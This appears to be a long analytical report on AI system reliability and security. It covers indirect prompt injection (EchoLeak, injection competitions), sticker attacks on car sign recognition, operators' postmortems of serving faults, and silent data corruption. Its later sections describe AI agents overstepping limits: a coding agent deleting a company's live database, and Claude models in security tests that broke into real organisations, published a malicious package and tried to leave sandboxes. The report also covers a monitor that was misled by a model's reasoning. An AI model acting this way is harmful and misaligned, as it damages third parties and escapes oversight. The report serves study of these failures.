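A language model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, including the developer's system prompt, the user's request and any email, document or web page that the software has fetched. A conventional database program can pass a command and its data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model not to follow instructions inside it, but this training does not guarantee that the model will ignore them.

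This makes indirect prompt injection possible. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines it as an attack in which the instructions are in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document or a web page. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that programmers can check database input against a fixed format, but that ordinary language is too flexible for this. The document is a legitimate input, but its author, who may be a stranger, can use the unspecified channel to control what the model does for the user.

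In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email from outside a company could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the company's emails and files, to send confidential information to the attacker. The employee who received the email did not have to click on anything, only to use Copilot later for ordinary work. Microsoft had installed several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions, but the attack got past all of them.

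Microsoft repaired the fault on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, saying it had no evidence of attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the fault's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes a similar fault in ChatGPT's research agent when connected to Gmail, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that case the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers could have missed the theft.

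According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stricter filtering of incoming content and, reportedly, an option to limit Copilot's use of messages from outside the organisation. That option makes Copilot less useful, because such messages often contain information the user needs. Neither change gives the model a separate channel for instructions.

Measurements from 2026 show that the problem is smaller but still present. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, and every model was vulnerable. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025.

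OpenAI published figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score of 99.99% against direct attempts to override the model's instructions and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are the shares of attacks resisted and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 24 indirect attempts, compared with about 6,900 direct ones. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again, and a successful injection does harm only if the agent can reach something valuable. Even so, a score of 97% is not reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of emails from strangers.

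OpenAI's score and the competition results come from different attacks and tasks, so they do not form a trend. Other reports from 2026 suggest that vendors have not solved the problem. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, all through the same underlying flaw. One of the products was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in the subject, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

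*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times. A resistance score could also mislead if most of the attacks in the test were variations on one idea.

### Altered traffic signs and real cars

Robustness proofs address whether a small change to one image can alter a model's answer. A car's sign-recognition system, however, processes many images of a sign as the car approaches, and the driver needs the right sign to appear on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks against this complete system.

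Wang and colleagues reproduced three attacks that use stickers to stop a model from detecting a sign. An attacker normally can't inspect the model in a commercial car, so the attacker designs the stickers for a publicly available model and hopes they also work on the car's. In the original papers, attacks transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average. The team borrowed or rented four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. These five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two public models, gave 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

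All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, labelled C2. The original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for these two attacks, so C2 was more vulnerable to them than those papers would suggest. But C2 recognised every altered speed limit sign. The third attack failed on all four cars, although it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper.

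To look for an explanation, the team parked each car in front of a sign, removed the sign after one to three seconds, and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still retained the sign. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically discards an object within about three seconds.

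With this design, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the entire approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack fools the model on any one stretch with probability x. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

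chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If x is 0.5 and m is 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of creating a false one is about 97%. Earlier papers usually averaged results over all images, which would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a more general version of these formulas to new measurements of the published attacks. Even when the attacker knew the model, the success rates for hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one attack, from 87.1% to 45.1% for another and from 47.5% to 5.2% for the third. When the attacker had to rely on transfer to other models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars.

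The formulas treat the stretches as independent, although a sticker that works at one distance may well work at the next. A more serious problem is that memory cannot explain all the results. Car C1 resisted all six attacks tried on it without memorising signs, while two attacks fooled C2 every time even though it did memorise them. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". The stickers may also have failed because the cars' recognition models differ too much from the public ones, but outsiders cannot check this.

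*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier given a more alarming impression, reporting that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. The two findings are compatible, since C2 also failed consistently, but fooling one system is weak evidence about others. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars and agreed not to identify the models. They report no repairs. They drove at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park, so their results do not show how often misread signs cause road accidents.

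A car that remembers the signs it has detected can be harder to fool than its recognition model when someone hides a sign, but easier to fool when someone puts up a false one. After accounting for this memory, the estimated success rate of one published attack method, when transferred to other models, was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating a false one. The per-image averages had ranked hiding above creating. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the cars, so the 64.2% figure remains a prediction. A robustness proof for the recognition model would not reveal either effect of memory, because the memory is in another part of the car's software. Similarly, analysing a speech recognition model would not have revealed that the microphone responds to light.

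## Operators' reports of faults in the serving infrastructure

The company that runs a product can trace a bad answer to a particular server, setting or compiler, while outside testers cannot. Some companies publish their findings in a postmortem, which describes an incident, its causes and the repairs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is unusually detailed about the company's serving infrastructure, the machines and software that run a trained model for customers.

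### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics cards and Google's TPUs, processors designed for neural networks. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic aims for equally good answers on all three kinds of hardware. Equal quality is what Zave and Jackson call a domain assumption, and a benchmark result predicts the quality of customers' answers only if that assumption holds. Three faults made it false in August and early September 2025.

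On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming option to let the model take in a million tokens at once, and ordinary short requests got worse answers there. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (the distribution of requests among servers) happened to send more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

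About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected. The actual harm was less evenly spread because the routing was "sticky": once a server had answered a request, it usually received the follow-up messages too. Some users therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The misrouting rate was much lower on the cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but was still extending it to Amazon's platform when it published the postmortem.

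A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the text. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

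### How a workaround hid a compiler fault

The remaining fault was in the step that picks each token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software draws only from the most likely tokens, adding them in descending order until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature zero, the software takes the most likely token instead of drawing at random. With either method, the most likely token should always be a candidate.

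Claude is too large for one chip, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of chips, and the software has to sort probabilities stored on different chips. The model computes these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but part of the TPU works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. A default setting allows XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, to convert some operations to fp32 to make them faster.

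Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. The first is ahead in fp32, but neighbouring bf16 values in this range are about 0.002 apart, so in bf16 both round to 0.4004 and the tokens tie. One operation may then treat the first token as the most likely while another picks the second. On Anthropic's servers, mismatches of this kind sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

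In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround for that case. They found the cause in August 2025, and on August 26 they deployed code that removed a mismatch between formats. They believed this solved the underlying problem, so they also removed the workaround.

But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used a method called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens. Its errors were supposed to affect only the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together), the compiled code sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or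 after the top-k step and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in its small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for all three, although it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. It then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some additional operations to fp32.

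Anthropic's engineers concluded that the initial mismatch was the expected behaviour of the setting that permits extra precision. The compiler had met its specification, but the code that picked tokens relied on an assumption that the default setting made false. The approximate search, however, was faulty. A proof about the model as a mathematical function would not have revealed either problem, just as proofs in real arithmetic do not reveal rounding errors.

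### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try it by hand and release it to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic explains that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still end in a correct answer. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, which made failing examples harder to find.

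The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

The tests missed the routing fault partly because it affected only 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, and a test needs a great many questions to detect so small a drop. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers could not have detected the fault. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that customers use.

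Anthropic's public status log for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company's first account was incomplete. On 9 September it listed two resolved faults, whose dates match those of the routing and compiler faults. Three days later, Anthropic added that the compiler fault had also affected Opus 3. The log has no entry for the stray characters, although Anthropic had reversed the change behind them a week before the 9 September update.

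### Later reports from operators

OpenAI investigated similar complaints that autumn about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, with the Codex team, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. The team trained statistical models to relate how many users kept returning each hour to details of their requests, including the software version, time of day and hardware. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, which showed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The data on returning users gave this finding some support, and OpenAI took those machines out of service.

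Some Codex users had also seen answers switch language mid-sentence, for example from English to Korean. The symptom resembled Anthropic's stray characters, but OpenAI traced it to a different cause, the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce so that its output fits a required format. This fault affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools in the text sent to the model, but concluded that they made no difference.

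In April 2026, Anthropic explained another month of complaints about Claude Code. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model servers worked properly this time, and three changes to the software around the model caused the problems. In one of these, on 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users disliked the change and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

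A bug introduced on 26 March was harder to find. Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made earlier changes. To reduce costs, engineers meant the software to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it went on deleting reasoning at every later turn of the session. The agent therefore had less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

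This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Staff were therefore testing a slightly different system from the one customers used. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, a measure OpenAI had also taken during its Codex investigation.

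The third change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had revealed no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the prompt, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

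In 2026, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, described faults that appeared only when its servers were busy. Users of its GLM-5 models got garbled or repetitive text during complex coding tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical post, engineers could reproduce the problem only after simulating the production system and increasing the load. Some machines processed the prompts while others generated the answers, and both used a store of intermediate results called the KV cache. The system could reassign part of this store to a new request before it had finished writing an earlier request's data there. In a separate fault, calculations could begin before the data they needed had loaded.

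Zhipu's servers already guessed upcoming tokens to save time, and the company detected bad answers by counting how many of these guesses the main model accepted. Unusually few accepted guesses indicated garbled text, and unusually many indicated repetition. The company then set the system to stop generating when either happened. The summary's error rates are inconsistent, so the summary is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often the errors occurred.

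### Answers that depend on other customers

Anthropic states in its 2025 postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Load can still change an answer unintentionally, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025. A busier server processes more requests in each batch. When a batch is large, each of a chip's cores can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software often splits a single sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

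Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation in language models' answers to the other requests a server is handling, rather than to the common explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card, the result was identical every time. They also point out that generating text normally involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers, but a customer controls only one of those requests, so other customers' requests are an unintended input.

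To measure the effect, the laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences can determine which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

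The laboratory then replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers had done little to optimize the new code. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a faster method that reduces the differences in output between number formats and adds less than 4% to response times for small batches. It does not guarantee identical outputs, so it may not satisfy an auditor who needs to replay a decision exactly.

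Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, so that experiment shows variation but not a loss of quality. Other work suggests that accuracy can vary too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites studies in which scores on the same tests at temperature zero differed by double-digit percentages between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. With bf16, even the length of the answers varied significantly, while 32-bit arithmetic made the results much more consistent. Szász and colleagues had shown that batch size could decide whether a deliberately altered network worked at all. The effects on these unaltered language models were smaller.

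Rounding differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates a model's answers and another updates its weights, and the two may round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers either added a statistical correction or made the two programs' arithmetic identical.

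### Chips that return wrong results

Rounding differences occur in hardware that is working as designed, but a defective chip can also return a plainly wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that although chips have strong protection against faults, some of their logic is unprotected, and even rare events matter when developers train a model on a huge cluster of graphics cards. Earlier observations came from clusters of ordinary processors. The study instead introduced faults into a detailed simulation of a data-centre graphics card, over three million simulator-hours, to learn what patterns of wrong numbers the faults produce.

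Recent experiments on language models have concentrated on training, where a numerical error can persist after the calculation that produced it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studied intermittent faults. Some corruption resembled harmless numerical noise. Other faults caused brief jumps in the training loss or spread invalid values through the calculation, and some left the model's weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run.

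Small errors are the hardest to detect. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports a test in which researchers deliberately corrupted values while training two small models and checked whether an alarm went off before the next update to the weights. The alarm caught 71% of 1,209 faults in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and 63% of the same number in a smaller Qwen model. For faults that altered only ten values, it caught 43% and 41%. It went off once in 1,628 fault-free steps, which is tolerable because the system just repeats the step. The researchers injected all these faults, so the results don't show how often chips fail in service. A fault of the same kind in a serving chip would corrupt customers' answers directly, and a company would not find it by testing the model on a healthy chip.

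### A coding agent with too much access

When a model can act on a live system, its specification leaves out surroundings that include passwords, access keys and other people's data. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry gives the date as 24 April 2026. PocketOS and Railway, which hosted the database, both published accounts.

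In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the live database, and Crane believed that the backups stored with it were gone too. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday, rental firms could not find the bookings of arriving customers.

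The model erred by deleting a volume nobody had asked it to delete, without checking what it contained. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The agent generated this explanation after the event, so it may not reflect what actually led to the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands. The rule's wording covers only Git commands, not databases, although its purpose is clear enough.

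The key's broad access was a separate failure. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete databases. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the key gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a key. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but concedes that the option was not obvious when creating one. If the key had worked only for domains, Railway's servers would have refused the request, and the same bad guess would have done no harm.

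Railway's programming interface carried out any request that came with a valid key, as its designers intended. This was reasonable, assuming that whoever held the key understood the request. Deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used had no such delay, which Railway has since added. Railway recovered all the data after Crane had published his account, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

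An agent with restricted access can still lack an understanding of its surroundings. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in which agents at Amazon ran more than 220 experiments to improve book recommendations. In the more expensive of two systems, 18% of experiments failed because of infrastructure problems such as a lack of memory. In the other system's worst run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program could not process a larger batch within its ten-minute limit, and the agent kept trying until a person intervened. The failures wasted computing time but did not damage a live service, and the agents' best designs still clearly outperformed those that engineers had tuned by hand.

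### What operators choose to publish

Outsiders cannot check figures such as Anthropic's 0.8% or OpenAI's 0.25%, because only the operators have the records. Operators also choose which incidents to describe, often in response to public complaints. Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to dissatisfied users, and Railway was responding to Crane's widely read post. This evidence omits faults that nobody noticed or that a company preferred not to discuss. Postmortems, like the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, therefore cannot show how common a mechanism is, and counting them would not show which company has the most reliable servers.

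In February 2026, Reuters summarised a *Financial Times* report that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system in December 2025, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that granted too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

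Both accounts can be true. Excessive permissions explain how the agent could delete an environment, but not why it would choose to, which Amazon's reply does not address. Amazon never published its internal report on the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected its cloud business "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes the company as saying only that the incident did not affect a "customer facing" service.

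Even a thorough and candid investigation can miss a fault, as OpenAI's investigation of Codex did. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user known as johnzfitch, traces the fault to a security step that ran whenever Codex started. OpenAI had released the step on 1 October 2025, a month before publishing its findings. The user reported the cause, with measurements, on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

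## Security tests mistakenly connected to the internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic published three accounts of failures in its security tests, and its explanation changed as it gathered more evidence. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a Claude model to measure how well it can attack computer systems. Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks for such tests, supplied the environments. According to the prompt, each model had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and several models broke into the systems of real organisations.

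The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a particular machine to retrieve secret information, the "flag". The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, so that the tests could measure their full ability. This is safe only if the test environment is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it at the time. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

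### What the models reached

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its intended target and then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user records, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems exposed login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

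The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The model searched for the target elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

A fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it gained control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. In this case and the research model's, the domain assumption that the exercise could still be completed was also false.

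### The search through old runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began to check its own records two days later. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had used a connection that was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped".

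Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the second day it had found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, and it published them on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The AI agent used for this search missed some of the runs that had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. One was the Opus 4.6 case, from January. The July account had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for longer than Anthropic first thought.

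Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

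Finding the known cases again shows only that the search can detect cases like them. Claude was also the reviewer, and in a separate trial, a monitor based on another Claude model flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it reviewed the records afterward, apparently because Mythos 5's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

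### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that a model could reasonably mistake a real system for part of the simulation, because capture-the-flag exercises instruct models to attack and often include realistic details, and the prompt had told these models they had no internet access. None of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and the newest of the three had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

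This interpretation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model believed it was in a simulation, though it already considered how far the model had gone less than ideal.

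Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described two faults in the models in addition to the operational one. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the set-up had contributed, since the prompt was false and one fictional company shared its name with a real website.

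By 9 September, Anthropic was calling these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" and treating them as its main findings about the models. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It still held that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, so the later assessment added a second cause and kept the first. It described both faults as more severe forms of behaviour it had seen before. It found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done.

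### Rerunning the incidents with different evidence

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. The researchers took the record of an incident up to a chosen action, changed something in it, and had the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks its target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

For Mythos 5, the researchers started the continuations at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. In about 11% of continuations from the original record, the model said that its target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real network, this rose to 88%. But the share of continuations in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, which is hard to reconcile with the July reading.

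Saying that a target might be real is weaker than concluding that it is. In another version, the researchers added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The results suggest that the model disregarded strong but inconclusive evidence that the target was real, not that it would knowingly attack a real target.

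Anthropic also tested how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence by showing other copies of the model each result from the original run, one at a time and without the preceding record. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the original model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of the results. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question in the other 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because only the copies had to answer the question, but this does not explain the 72% that the original model attributed to the simulation.

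The model's answers also changed as the run went on. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to around 15% about 180 actions later, and was close to zero by the time it published the package. The answers also depended partly on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

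The model seemed to keep going because of its own recent actions. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

The research model's good behaviour at the end of its run was unusual. When Anthropic reran that point, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would take about 12 stretches, or 120 actions, to reach an even chance of stopping. If the chances are not independent, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The July account had presented a single fortunate outcome as a sign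 that the newest model behaved better.

This model had at least tested whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence it found did point to a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But it classed 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy classed 66% as real. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a task it believed had become impossible, without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The harness was therefore probably part of the cause, because it had not originally given the model this option.

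Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding further evidence that the company was real, a record showing a long-established business, only reduced the share of continuations in which the model engaged the company's system from 69% to 67%. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and the model mostly read without changing anything. A direct instruction not to access the system reduced it to zero.

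Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. Each continuation starts from a record of the model's earlier actions, so the model may repeat misconduct that it would not have begun by itself. Other language models graded the results, and in longer continuations a Claude model also invented the network's replies. Comparisons between versions of the same record are more reliable than the absolute rates, because a grader's errors should affect both versions similarly. Anthropic also looked for signs of unstated doubts in the models' internal activity, but considered the results only weak evidence.

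### Replications in a simulation

Anthropic built new exercises with simulated networks to see whether the behaviour was confined to a few runs. In one exercise, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%.

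Other exercises gave a model ordinary programming tasks that it could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. The table shows the percentage of capture-the-flag runs in which the model took a severely harmful action and the percentage of programming runs in which it tried to leave the sandbox.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
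|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Anthropic's figures show Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all its replications. The capture-the-flag results also do not show steady improvement. Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are older than Mythos 5, had lower rates than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier in the capture-the-flag exercise, while attempts to leave the sandbox became less common in the newest models.

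The replication's results are hard to interpret, mainly because it really was a simulation. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A model that accurately recognises simulations and attacks only in them could get the same score as one that would also call the real internet fake. Anthropic considers a harmful action troubling in either case, because a model may not be able to tell a simulation from the real internet reliably. But the 31% and 33% are not estimates of how often the newer models would attack real organisations. The program running the exercise also tried to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates.

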